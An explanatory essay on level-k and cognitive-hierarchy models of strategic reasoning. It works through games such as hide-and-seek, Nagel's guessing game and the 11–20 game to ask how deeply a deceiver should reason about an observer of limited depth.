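# How deep to reason about an observer who reasons only a few levels deep

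## What does it mean to reason several levels deep about someone else?

When two people try to outguess each other, each has a reason to think about what the other is thinking. Since both do this, the thoughts nest. He may think about what she will do, then what she expects him to do, then what she thinks he expects her to do. Economists and psychologists call the number of nested steps the depth of reasoning and have built several models of people who stop after only a few.

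*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) discusses a version of hide-and-seek that Ariel Rubinstein and Amos Tversky ran as an experiment. One player hides a prize in one of four boxes in a row, labeled A, B, A, A, and the other may open one box. A level-0 seeker gives no thought to the hider and opens a box that catches the eye, either the B or one at the end of the row. A level-1 hider expects this and uses the third box, the inconspicuous A in the middle. A level-2 seeker expects that hider and opens the third box. A level-3 hider expects that seeker and uses any other box, so a level-4 seeker skips the third box. A level-5 hider therefore uses the third box again.

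Nothing in the game ends this chain of reasoning. The choices repeat as the chain continues, so a hider who thinks five steps ahead leaves the prize in the same place as one who thinks one step ahead. It may therefore be hard to tell from a single choice how deeply someone thought.

Game theory usually ends this chain of reasoning with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player does as well as possible given what the others actually do. In this game, both players pick a box at random, and the seeker wins a quarter of the time. The equilibrium requires each player to have correct beliefs about the other. Models of limited depth drop that requirement but still assume that each player does as well as possible given their beliefs.

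### Level-k players

A *best response* is the action that earns most, given what one expects the other party to do. The *level-0 anchor* is the assumed behaviour of a player who does not think about the other player at all. A *level-k player* best-responds to the belief that the other is at level k−1. If a(k) stands for the action at level k and BR for the best response, the whole model is

a(k) = BR(a(k−1)),

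with the anchor supplying a(0). A level-k player with k of at least 1 is therefore perfectly rational apart from one possibly mistaken belief, which is about how far the other person thinks.

The idea predates the formal models, which came in the 1990s. The economist Oskar Morgenstern remarked in 1935 that the chain of mutual guesses breaks off fairly soon, in a passage that Liu and Ziegler (2025) quote at the start of *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*. A year later, John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. Stahl and Wilson (1994), in *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players*, had people play a series of small matrix games and sorted them by the model of other players that best fitted their choices. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, turned Keynes's contest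 into a number-guessing game. Groups of 15 to 18 people each named a number from 0 to 100, and the prize went to whoever came closest to p times the group's average, where p was a fraction, such as 2/3, known to everyone.

Random guesses average 50, so Nagel took 50 as the starting point. With p = 2/3, a level-1 player names 33, a level-2 player names 22, and a level-k player names 50 × p^k. As k grows, these numbers shrink towards 0, the only equilibrium. First-round guesses bunched around the level-1 and level-2 numbers, and the bunches moved when Nagel changed p, which is hard to explain if people were guessing at random.

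### The cognitive hierarchy

There is something odd about a level-3 player who believes that everybody else is at exactly level 2. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a variant in which each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. If f(h) is the true share of players at level h, a level-k player takes the shares from level 0 to level k−1 and scales them up until they add to one:

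g_k(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + … + f(k−1)).

The player correctly estimates the relative numbers of people who reason less deeply, but ignores anyone who reasons as deeply or more deeply. Camerer and colleagues defend this assumption by citing evidence that people overrate their own relative skill.

They use a Poisson distribution for the shares, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, whose single parameter τ is the average level. They argue that working memory limits how many steps people can reason. A level-k player has to do all the calculations of the lower levels and then combine them, so fewer and fewer people should manage each further step. If the ratio f(k)/f(k−1) is proportional to 1/k, the Poisson formula follows. They found that an average of about 1.5 fits many games.

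With p = 2/3 and τ = 1.5, the two models give these guesses in Nagel's game:

| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive-hierarchy guess | Poisson share of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 22% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 13% |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 5% |

The level-k guesses keep falling, while the cognitive-hierarchy guesses have almost stopped changing by level 4. In the hierarchy, thinkers at higher levels have a more accurate picture of the population, so two thinkers at neighbouring high levels have nearly the same beliefs and earnings. Under the level-k rule, beliefs drift further from the truth as the level rises, which Camerer and colleagues criticise.

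That makes the hierarchy sound more sensible, but it doesn't show that people think that way. When Crawford and colleagues wrote their survey, no study had cleanly separated the two models by the decisions they predict. In one set of experiments, however, subjects had to look up hidden payoffs, and their searches fitted the level-k model better. They mostly looked up only what that model requires and skipped the extra information that a mixture calls for. The level-k formula is in any case the natural tool when the opponent's level is known, while the mixture matters more when the opponent is a stranger drawn from a crowd.

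### Why the anchor carries so much weight

Crawford and colleagues report that, in estimates that properly allow for errors, the share of people who play at level 0 is usually zero or small. Level 0, the anchor, exists mainly in other players' reasoning. A level-1 player assumes the opponent plays at level 0, a level-2 player assumes the opponent is a level-1 player who assumes this, and so on. Changing the assumed level-0 behavior can therefore change the action at every level.

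In Nagel's game, the same guess can count as deep or shallow reasoning depending on where the analyst thinks the reasoning began. If it starts from 100, the highest number allowed, and p = 2/3, the first three steps lead to 67, 44 and 30. If it starts from 50, the first step leads to 33. A guess of 30 is therefore almost exactly three steps down from 100, but also not far from one step down from 50. With p = 1/2, the two sequences share the numbers 50, 25 and 12.5, and Nagel also used 2/3 partly to tell them apart.

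Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski gathered some direct evidence about where people start by having two-person teams discuss their guess by chat before committing to it. According to Crawford and colleagues, more than half of the players reasoned up from a naive starting point, and most of those assumed the others were guessing at random. The starting point varied between players, although the standard models assume that everyone shares the same one.

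In the four-box game, a random anchor can't explain why labels affect people's choices. If the seeker is equally likely to open any box, every hiding place is equally good, and the level-k model makes the same prediction as the equilibrium, in which labels make no difference. Yet 37% of hiders and 46% of seekers chose the third box, and seekers found the prize 32% of the time instead of the 25% that equilibrium predicts. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri reproduced this pattern by assuming an anchor that favours eye-catching boxes, as in the count of levels above. For games with messages, the usual anchor is a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes it.

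One worry is that an analyst who may pick a new anchor for every game can explain almost anything. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014) tested this in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?* by giving people coordination, discoordination and hide-and-seek games with the same labels. If level-0 behaviour depended only on the labels, choices in the three games would fit together in certain ways, whichever label was most striking, but they did not. This result doesn't undermine the logic of stacked best responses, but it means that an anchor from one setting can't be assumed to hold in another. To outguess a shallow reasoner, one has to know where that person's reasoning begins as well as where it ends.

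### Theory of mind over repeated play

Level-k models were designed for first encounters, but over many rounds a player can also learn by watching the opponent. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others and use these to predict what they will do. Its *order* is the number of beliefs or desires nested in the reasoning. Someone who only notices how often an opponent goes left is using order 0. "She expects me on the left" is order 1, and "she thinks that I think she will go left" is order 2.

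Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, turned this idea into a family of artificial players, the *k-ToM agents*. In repeated hide-and-seek with two boxes, a 0-ToM agent treats its opponent like a coin whose bias is unknown and may drift. After each round, it compares the opponent's choice with its prediction and corrects its estimate of the bias, by more when it is less certain. It then chooses the box with the higher expected payoff, apart from a little random noise.

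A 1-ToM agent assumes that it faces this kind of learner. It does not know how fast the opponent revises its estimates or how noisy its choices are, so it infers both from the opponent's behaviour. It then works out what the opponent must expect and acts against that. If a hider has used the left box in seven of the last ten rounds, a 0-ToM seeker will tend to look left, and a 1-ToM hider will predict this and switch to the right. From order 2 upwards, the agent must also learn its opponent's order. A 2-ToM agent assumes that its opponent is of order 0 or order 1, keeps a probability for each, and raises the probability of the order that correctly predicts the opponent's choices.

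Agents of different orders behave differently. In Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), *The Social Bayesian Brain*, simulated agents played many rounds against a random opponent. The 0-ToM agents tended to copy the opponent's recent choices, the 1-ToM agents tended to alternate their own, and the 2-ToM agents mixed the two. A simple linear formula based on past moves predicted 86% of the lowest-order agents' choices and 72% of the highest-order agents' choices.

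So an order describes a way of learning, whereas a level describes a policy. Given the anchor, a level-1 hider in the four-box game uses the third box every time. A 1-ToM hider may go left today and right tomorrow, because the best hiding place depends on what the opponent has seen so far. A k-ToM agent's beliefs resemble those of a player in the cognitive hierarchy, since both allow for every lower type, but the k-ToM agent learns which type it is facing rather than relying on a population average. Both families of models have the same weakness, which is that they depend on what is assumed about the lowest type. Devaine and colleagues concede that the choice of the lowest order is somewhat arbitrary and that every higher order depends on it.

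Level numbers differ between these literatures, which causes confusion. A 0-ToM agent forms an expectation and best-responds to it, so in level-k terms it is at level 1, with the opponent's past frequencies as its anchor. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024), a paper on language models, starts its scale at −1, for an agent that considers only its own policy. Even within economics, a study of internet providers by Avi Goldfarb and Botao Yang used a "level 0" manager who maximises profit as if there were no competitors, which Crawford and colleagues regard as closer to level 1. From here on, level 0 means the anchor, and level k is k best responses above it. The k-ToM agents keep their usual names, with order k corresponding to level k+1, so a gap of one order is also a gap of one level.

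### Capacity and played level

A chess master playing a child can calculate far ahead but may still set a crude trap that any club player would spot, because the child is likely to walk into it. The master's *capacity*, the greatest number of levels he or she can work through, is high, but the *played level*, the level that the action matches, is low. Programmers of game-playing machines met the same distinction. The dominant method in chess assumed a flawless opponent when choosing each move. According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), researchers recognised that a program could do better by using knowledge of a real player's limitations.

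In level-k terms, a player who can reason five levels deep but expects a level-2 opponent should play at level 3, since level 3 is by definition the best response to level 2. An onlooker who saw only the move would put that player's depth at 3. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2016) models a player's own depth of reasoning separately from the player's beliefs about the opponent's limits.

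Most earlier models conflate a cap on someone's reasoning with a belief about how deeply their opponents reason, and the models' developers disagree on what k measures. Camerer and colleagues appeal to the limits of the brain. Crawford and colleagues think that people stop early mainly because they expect others to stop early, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Liu and Ziegler point out that the standard models provide no way to distinguish the two explanations. The k-ToM agents are similarly ambiguous, since they can be described as unlimited reasoners who start out convinced that everyone else is simpler. Newer experiments favour the explanation based on beliefs, but in *Reasoning about Others’ Reasoning*, Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2026) still consider it unsettled how generally this holds.

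The difference matters in practice to anyone who hopes to exploit a shallow reasoner. Someone at the limit of their capacity will stay at that level, at least for the moment, but someone who stops there because of a belief about others can reason more deeply as soon as something makes them doubt it.

Suppose an *observer* watches another party's actions or messages and draws conclusions from them, but reasons only k levels deep. A *deceiver* gains if the observer draws a false conclusion. How many levels should the deceiver work through, and does the observer's limit also cap how many levels of recursion the deception needs?

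## Why is one level above the opponent enough, and when does going further lose?

In the four-box game, the hider is the deceiver and the seeker is the observer. Suppose the hider knows that this seeker reasons exactly two levels deep and will therefore open the third box. A level-3 hider puts the prize in any other box and keeps it. A level-5 hider reasons two steps further, concludes that the seeker will avoid the third box, and puts the prize there, where the seeker always finds it.

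The level-5 hider's extra steps are logically correct, but they apply to a cleverer seeker than the one who is actually playing.

### The rule

Let u(s, t) be what a player earns from action s when the opponent takes action t. A level-k opponent takes the action a(k), so the most that anyone can earn against this opponent is the highest value of u(s, a(k)) over all available actions s. The action that earns this is BR(a(k)), and the level-k model defines a(k+1) as exactly that. For every level m, then,

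u(a(m), a(k)) ≤ u(a(k+1), a(k)).

This follows from the definition. The level-(k+1) player chooses the best response to a(k), and a level-50 player has the same actions to choose from, so it can't do better against a level-k opponent. A player who plays at level m instead of k+1 loses the difference between the two payoffs, which is zero only when a(m) is also a best response to a(k).

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) use the rule to grade language models. They tell a model how deeply its opponent reasons, and if the opponent is at level j, they accept only the level-(j+1) action as correct.

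The rule assumes that the player knows the opponent's anchor and level and can count on the opponent to play the level-k action without error. It also assumes that the opponent can't watch the reply and adjust. If several actions tie as best responses, the analyst has to choose which to call a(k+1), but the choice doesn't affect the player's payoff in this round because the tied actions all earn the same.

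The rule also works in the level-k model but usually fails in the cognitive hierarchy when the opponent's level is certain, because a player in the hierarchy replies to a mix of all lower levels. In Nagel's number game with p = 2/3, a large crowd of the hierarchy's level-2 players would all guess 26.7, which makes the target 17.8. The level-3 guess is 23.9 and the level-4 guess is 22.8, both too high.

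Playing more than one level above the opponent is called *overshoot*. The inequality shows that overshoot never gains anything, but not how much it loses, which varies widely between games.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Let the anchor be rock, and let the opponent be at level 1 and therefore play paper.

| Level | Move | Result against paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | rock | loses |
| 1 | paper | ties |
| 2 | scissors | wins |
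| 3 | rock | loses |
| 4 | paper | ties |
| 5 | scissors | wins |

After level 2, the results keep repeating in the same order. The worst mistake is going exactly one step too far. A level-3 player expects scissors, plays rock, and loses to the opponent's paper. Someone who hadn't thought about the opponent at all would also have played rock and lost.

Overshooting by two levels is less bad than overshooting by one, and overshooting by three does no harm. The level-5 player wins only by coincidence, because this player expects a level-4 opponent, who would play paper, and the real opponent happens to play paper too. The harm from overshooting therefore need not grow with its size. In this game, it depends only on the remainder when the difference between the two players' levels is divided by three.

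### The 11–20 game

In rock-paper-scissors a player can only win, tie or lose. A game in which each level earns a different sum better shows how much money overshooting can cost. Arad and Rubinstein designed such a game in *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (2012) to make levels of reasoning easy to read from people's choices. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

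The natural starting point is 20, the largest sum on offer and the obvious request for someone who isn't thinking about the other player. A level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on down to 11 at level 9. Nobody can undercut a request of 11, so the best reply is to take the largest certain sum, 20, and the chain starts again.

Against a level-1 opponent, who asks for 19 shekels, a level-2 player gets 18 plus the bonus, or 38. A level-3 player asks for 17, misses the bonus and gets 17, which is less than the 20 that a level-0 player gets without any thought. The first unnecessary step therefore costs 21 shekels, and each further step costs one more, which leaves a level-9 player with 11.

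The 21 shekels are the lost bonus of 20 plus one certain shekel given up by asking for less. Arad and Rubinstein also ran a version of the game that removes this one-shekel loss. A player who picks 20 gets 20, while every other number pays 17, plus the bonus if it is exactly one below the opponent's. Level 2 now earns 37 against level 1, and every level from 3 to 9 earns 17, so the size of the overshoot doesn't matter until the chain returns to 20.

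Playing the equilibrium doesn't help the deep thinker either. In the original game, the equilibrium strategy is to choose a request from 15 to 20 at random, usually one of the lower ones. Against an opponent who always asks for 19, this strategy earns 19.75 shekels on average, about half of what the level-2 request earns.

The player doesn't need to be certain of the opponent's level for the rule to work here. Arad and Rubinstein calculate that 18 is still the best request for anyone who thinks more than 52.5% of the others will ask for 19. If the player expects a smaller share to ask for 19, the best request depends on what else the others may do.

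### Games in which each extra level costs a little

The drop from 38 to 17 comes from the word "exactly" in the rules. Arad and Rubinstein contrast their game with the Traveler's Dilemma, an older game by the economist Kaushik Basu in which any request below the other player's earns the bonus. *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009) gives a version with requests of up to 200. If both players ask for the same amount, each gets it. Otherwise, the player who asked for less gets their own request plus 2, and the other gets that same lower request minus 2.

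Mohlin's anchor is a player who asks for a random amount. The best reply to that is 196, so level 1 asks for 196, level 2 for 195 and level 3 for 194. Against a level-1 opponent, the different levels earn the following amounts in the three money games:

| Level | 11–20 game | 11–20 game with flat payment | Traveler's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 37 | 197 |
| 3 | 17 | 17 | 196 |
| 4 | 16 | 17 | 195 |
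| 5 | 15 | 17 | 194 |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, a player who reasons one or two levels too deep loses very little, but the losses add up with further levels. In equilibrium, both players ask for the lowest amount allowed, and a player who reasons all the way to that point earns almost nothing against an opponent who asks for 196.

Mohlin treats the Traveler's Dilemma as one of a class of games he calls Machiavellian, whose strategies can be ordered from most naive to most devious. The best reply to any strategy except the most devious is a more devious one, and a player earns less the further they move from that reply in either direction. No single strategy is best against all the less devious ones, so a player has to choose based on the strategy they expect from the opponent.

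He takes his illustration from Emil Menzel's experiments with chimpanzees. A low-ranking chimpanzee named Belle had seen where the experimenters hid food. Whenever she uncovered it, a dominant chimpanzee named Rock attacked her and took it all. When she began to sit on the food until he left, he learned to push her aside and search the spot. When she stopped short of the food, he searched the grass around her. She then sat further and further away and waited for him to look elsewhere, but he sometimes wandered off, then turned around just as she was about to uncover the food. When the experimenters hid an extra piece about ten feet from the main pile, she led him to that piece and ran for the pile while he was taking it.

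Each of Belle's tricks answered what Rock was doing at the time. If she had kept well away from the food from the start, when sitting on it still fooled him, she would have had further to run and gained nothing.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Nagel's game has one fixed prize, and a player gets all of it or none unless there is a tie. A player can miss the best number and still win the whole prize, as long as everyone else is further from it.

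Suppose everyone else in a very large group is at level 1 and guesses 33.3. The target is then 22.2, which is the level-2 guess. A level-3 player guesses 14.8 and misses by 7.4, but still wins because the others miss by 11.1. A level-4 player guesses 9.9, misses by 12.3 and loses. A player who makes the equilibrium guess of 0 misses by 22.2 and also loses.

The same holds at any level. If all the others name c, the target is 2c/3, and any guess between c/3 and c is closer to it than theirs. A player who goes one level too deep names 4c/9, which is inside that range. A player who goes two levels too deep names 8c/27, which is just below it. With fewer than 26 players, though, that player's own guess lowers the average enough for 8c/27 to win narrowly.

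This leniency depends on all the other players thinking alike. If just one of them guesses 22, the level-3 player wins nothing. Real groups are varied. In Nagel's first rounds with p = 2/3, the average guess was 36.73, so the best guess was about 25. About a quarter of the guesses were close to the level-2 number. Nobody guessed 0, which would have missed the target by more than 20.

Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the results after each one. The guesses fell toward the equilibrium of 0 every time, and by the last round the averages in the four groups with p = 2/3 were between 3.2 and 16.7. Even so, 0 was not the best reply in any round, so a player who chose it because it was the equilibrium would have guessed too low.

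However, whether overshooting loses under these rules depends on the number of players. With only two, it never loses, because the target is a third of the sum of the two guesses and the lower guess is always closer to it. Against one level-1 opponent, levels 2, 3 and 4 all win, and so does a guess of 0. Nagel notes that 0 is weakly dominant in this case, meaning no other guess ever does better.

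### When overshoot is harmless

The sequence of best responses explains much of this variation. Zhang and Sarkar point out that if the players choose from a limited range of whole numbers, the sequence must eventually repeat a number. If each number always has the same best response, the sequence from then on either stays at one number or repeats a cycle.

Overshooting does little harm when the sequence of best responses settles quickly. In a coordination game, each action is the best response to itself, so the sequence settles after one step. Suppose two hunters each choose between a stag, which is worth 4 if both go after it and nothing otherwise, and a hare, which is always worth 3. Against someone who chooses at random, the stag is worth 2 on average, so a level-1 hunter takes the hare. The best reply to a hare hunter is also to hunt hares, so every higher level does the same. Mohlin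 finds that all levels above 0 do equally well in such games, so a higher level has no advantage.

Many games with a single sensible answer behave similarly. One action strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the opponent does. A player can simplify a game by deleting dominated actions, then repeatedly deleting any that become dominated as a result. Crawford and colleagues note that in two-person games a level-k player's action always survives k rounds of this. If two rounds leave only one action for each player, everyone at level 2 or above takes it. So in simple games, low-level players often make the equilibrium choice without working out the equilibrium.

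*Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl, 1991) compares thinkers of various depths with players who always take one fixed action. In games where this kind of reasoning leaves a single action, Stahl says that "being right is just as good as being smart", since players whose fixed action happens to be that one end up doing as well as the deepest thinkers.

A sequence can settle quickly and still allow some loss at the lowest levels. Mohlin gives a three-action example in which both players face the payoffs below.

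| Own action | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Against a level-0 player who chooses at random, B earns 2.67 on average and C earns 2.33, so a level-1 player chooses B. C is the best reply to both B and C, so every player at level 2 or above chooses C. Reasoning more than one level above the opponent therefore loses nothing against an opponent at level 1 or above, but it loses a third of a point against the random player, whether one reasons at level 2 or level 200.

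In a game where best replies cycle, different levels can choose the same action, so reasoning too many levels ahead does no harm if it leads back to the right action. Zhang and Sarkar give the example of two players who each claim part of a pool of items. If the claims are compatible, both players get what they claimed; otherwise, both get nothing. The best reply is to claim whatever the other player leaves.

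Suppose the pool is ten coins and a level-0 player claims six. Level 1 then claims four, level 2 claims six, as level 0 did, and level 3 claims four. Against a level-1 opponent, levels 2, 4 and 6 all get six coins, so reasoning two levels further than necessary loses nothing. Reasoning one level too far leads to a claim of four, which leaves two coins unclaimed. Against a level-2 opponent, reasoning one level too far is much worse, because both players claim six and neither gets any coins.

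Longer cycles of best responses can look erratic. Zhang and Sarkar built a variant of the 11–20 game with five players in a ring. Each player asks for an amount from 1 to 20 and gets a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, or a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. Level 0 asks for 20, and successive levels ask for 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 and then 20 again. If both neighbours are at level 1 and ask for 17, a level-2 player earns 24. Level 3 earns 11, level 4 earns 18 and level 7 earns 19, so overshooting by one level again loses the most.

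### Thinking deeply and expecting depth in others

Players in these games lose when they overestimate the opponent's level. Someone who plays at level m expects an opponent at level m−1, and so overestimates a level-k opponent by m−1−k levels. A player who can think nine levels deep doesn't have to make this mistake, and so is not at a disadvantage against a simpler opponent, at least when the opponent's level is known.

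In the 11–20 game, suppose a player who can reason nine levels deep faces a level-1 opponent. If the player knows the opponent's level, they request 18 shekels and receive 38. If they instead assume that the opponent thinks eight levels deep, they request 11 and receive 11. A player who can reason only two levels deep, but knows what the opponent will do, also earns 38.

A player facing a level-k opponent needs enough capacity to reason at level k+1. For example, a player who can't get beyond level 1 can't work out the reply to a level-1 opponent. Capacity above k+1 neither helps nor hurts, apart from the effort of using it. The same applies when the moves are lies and truths rather than sums of money.

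In one version of Mohlin's model, players can't see how deeply anyone else thinks, and each acts on a fixed belief about the population. In the other, a player can recognise anyone who thinks less deeply and respond to what that person will actually do. With this ability, a level-2 player in the Traveler's Dilemma asks for 196 against a level-0 opponent and 195 against a level-1 opponent. Against the level-0 opponent, the player earns the most by playing at a level below their capacity.

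Reasoning through several levels often takes little effort. Arad and Rubinstein observe that a level-3 player only has to work out what level 0 does, then how level 1 replies, then how level 2 replies, remembering just the latest answer each time. The player doesn't have to hold in mind a sentence such as "she thinks that I think that she thinks". In their game, each step means subtracting one.

Yet few of their subjects chose numbers that would take more than three steps. They went no further in the flat-payment version, where every number below 20 cost the same, so the cost of asking for less was not what stopped them. Six students wrote in their explanations that the chain leads back to 20, which suggests they had followed it to the end. Arad and Rubinstein infer that people stop because they don't believe others take more than two steps. They allow that this belief may itself reflect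 a general difficulty with deeply nested thoughts.

A more direct test is to change the opponents while keeping the players' abilities the same. Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, had undergraduates play the two-thirds game against graduate students trained in such games. Their guesses tended to reflect higher levels of reasoning than those of undergraduates who played each other. The two groups presumably had similar abilities, so at least some undergraduates must have reasoned less deeply than they could when playing each other. Another group knew they were playing against computers that chose numbers at random. The best guess in that case is near 33, however deeply a player can reason, and anything much lower is overshoot.

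A player can also overshoot with a correct belief about the opponent. When Zhang and Sarkar let language models infer a level-0 opponent's behaviour from its past moves, the models described the opponent correctly but then reasoned several steps too far. Their error was continuing to reason after they had worked out the reply to that opponent.

Limited capacity gives a player some protection against overshooting. A player who can reason only two levels deep can't overshoot a level-1 opponent, even if they greatly overestimate that opponent and reason as deeply as they can. A player who can reason nine levels deep can overshoot the same opponent by up to seven levels. A deceiver who already thinks one level deeper than the observer therefore gains more from finding out how the observer reasons than from learning to reason more deeply.

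## What is the best depth when the observer's level is unknown?

A deceiver rarely knows exactly how deeply an observer reasons. Usually the deceiver has only a rough idea of how such people think, and perhaps some past behaviour to go on. The rule of playing one level above the opponent then doesn't specify a single level to play.

Let p_k be the probability that the opponent is at level k. The expected payoff from action s is

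U(s) = p_0 u(s, a(0)) + p_1 u(s, a(1)) + p_2 u(s, a(2)) + …

and the best reply is the action that makes this sum largest. There are two tempting shortcuts, which are to play one level above the average opponent or one level above the deepest one. Both can fail. Take the 11–20 game, in which players receive what they ask for, plus 20 shekels for asking exactly one less than the other. Suppose half the possible opponents are at level 0 and ask for 20, and the other half are at level 2 and ask for 18. The average level is 1, so the first shortcut leads to the level-2 request of 18. Nobody asks for 19, so this request never wins the bonus and earns 18. One level above the deepest opponent is a request of 17, which earns 27 on average. The best request is 19, which earns 29.

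### A crowd of mixed levels

Now suppose 20% of opponents are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 22% at higher levels.

| Request | Level | Chance of the bonus | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | none | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 20% | 23.0 |
| 18 | 2 | 33% | 24.6 |
| 17 | 3 | 25% | 22.0 |
| 16 | 4 | at most 22% | at most 20.4 |

The best request is 18, even though almost half the opponents are at level 2 or above. If the last group are all at level 3, asking for 16 to prepare for them earns only 0.4 shekels more than asking for 20 without thinking.

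These shares are invented for illustration, and the table assumes that each level makes its level-k request. A modest shift in the shares would change the answer. Each step down gives up one certain shekel, which is worth as much as a 5-percentage-point greater chance of the 20-shekel bonus. Asking for 18 therefore beats asking for 19 only if level 1's share exceeds level 0's by more than 5 points. If 5 points of the population moved from level 1 to level 0, asking for 19 would earn 24.0 and asking for 18 would earn 23.6. If 7 points moved from level 1 to level 2 instead, 17 would become the best request, earning 23.4 against 23.2 for 18. Justifying 16 would take a bigger change. As long as 20% of opponents are at level 0, asking for 19 earns 23.0, so 16 can beat it only if more than 35% are at level 3.

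In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment with 108 economics students in Tel Aviv, 6% asked for 20, 12% for 19, 30% for 18, 32% for 17, 6% for 16, and the rest for less. Against this group, a request of 17 earns 23.0 shekels on average, 16 earns 22.4 and 18 earns 20.4. The average request was 17.1, so going one step below it means asking for 16, which again is not the best choice. Someone who trusted the invented shares above would have asked for 18 and earned, on average, 2.6 shekels less than by asking for 17.

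When nothing is known about the particular opponent, estimates from earlier experiments are a reasonable starting point. Crawford and colleagues report that these estimates concentrate on one to three steps of reasoning. That still leaves three candidate replies, only one of which earns the bonus in the 11–20 game.

### Learning the level from play

If the same two players meet repeatedly, each move is evidence about the opponent's level. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each level:

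new p_k = old p_k × P(move | level k) / total,

where P(move | level k) is the chance that a level-k player would make the observed move, and the total is the sum of the products over all levels, which makes the new probabilities add to one.

In rock-paper-scissors with rock as the anchor, suppose the opponent is equally likely to be at level 0, 1, 2 or 4. Real players are noisy, so assume that a player at any level makes the intended move 80% of the time and each of the other two moves 10% of the time. The opponent plays paper, then scissors, then paper.

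| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended move | rock | paper | scissors | paper |
| Before play | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After paper | 6% | 44% | 6% | 44% |
| After scissors | 4% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| After paper again | 1% | 47% | 6% | 47% |

In the first round, the products are 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for levels 1 and 4 and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 for the other two. The four products add up to 0.45, so levels 1 and 4 each get 0.2 / 0.45, or 44%. The scissors in the second round looks like level 2 but could be a slip, and the third round makes it more likely that it was. Without the noise, the scissors would have ruled out levels 1 and 4 permanently.

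Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, use a model of this kind to describe how people play. After each update, the simulated player weights each level's predicted move by that level's probability and replies to the resulting mixture. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, use a simpler rule, in which the player replies only to the most likely level. This rule can fail when several levels share a move. Suppose level 2, which plays scissors, has a probability of 36%, while levels 1 and 4, which both play paper, have 32% each. The player replies to level 2 with rock, but there is a 64% chance that the opponent means to play paper, which beats rock. Buergi and colleagues found that people's choices fitted the mixture rule better than the simpler one. Most of their participants worked out the right level, and so did the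 GPT-5 agents that Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*.

How long this takes depends on how much the moves reveal. Yoshida and colleagues simulated two hunters on a line of 16 positions, with a rabbit at the fourth and a stag at the twelfth. Both hunters started at the first position, so their early steps led towards both animals and gave little evidence of which one they were after. In one set of simulations, identifying a hunter's level took about 60 moves. In another, in which the hunters adapted to each other, they found the right level after about 20.

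### Levels that act alike

More rounds will not separate level 1 from level 4 in the table above. Both intend to play paper, so every move multiplies their probabilities by the same number, and the ratio between them does not change. For that reason, Stepanik (2023), in *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k*, considers only levels 0 to 3 in this game. In the simulations by Yoshida and colleagues, hunters at level 4 and above behaved almost identically. Random players are also hard to place, because a random run of moves can resemble the play of any level. Stepanik trained a neural network on people's games against bots and found that its activity identified level-1 and level-2 bots with more confidence than level-0 bots.

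This ambiguity is harmless within the current game, because the same reply works best against opponents who act alike. It matters if the deceiver moves to a game where those opponents act differently. In the 11–20 game, for example, a level-1 player asks for 19 and a level-4 player asks for 16, so the deceiver would have to guess the observer's level again.

The same can happen in more complicated games. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) had students play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting pays more in any single round but both players do better if both cooperate. Each student picked one of ten strategies for a whole game and, in the first and last games, also reported what they expected others to pick. Two students might both choose to defect in every round, one because she thinks others pick a strategy at random, which makes her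 level 1, and the other because she thinks others will always defect, which makes her level 2. Gill and Rosokha could tell such students apart because they had asked the students what they believed. A deceiver usually can't ask, and has to wait for a situation where the two types would act differently.

A more serious problem is that the opponent may not fit any of the candidates. Albrecht and Stone note that beliefs can often settle on the right description of an opponent after a few observations if that description, or one close to it, is among the candidates. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) examines when such beliefs become correct, and its results also depend on the right description being included. If it isn't, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the candidates, so a wrong one can look almost certain.

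The list can be wrong about the anchor as well as the level. Liu and Ziegler show that if the anchor could be anything, and we assume only that players expect opponents of a lower level, even a high-level player might take any action that is a best reply to some belief. The deceiver would then learn only that the observer is rational from knowing the observer's level.

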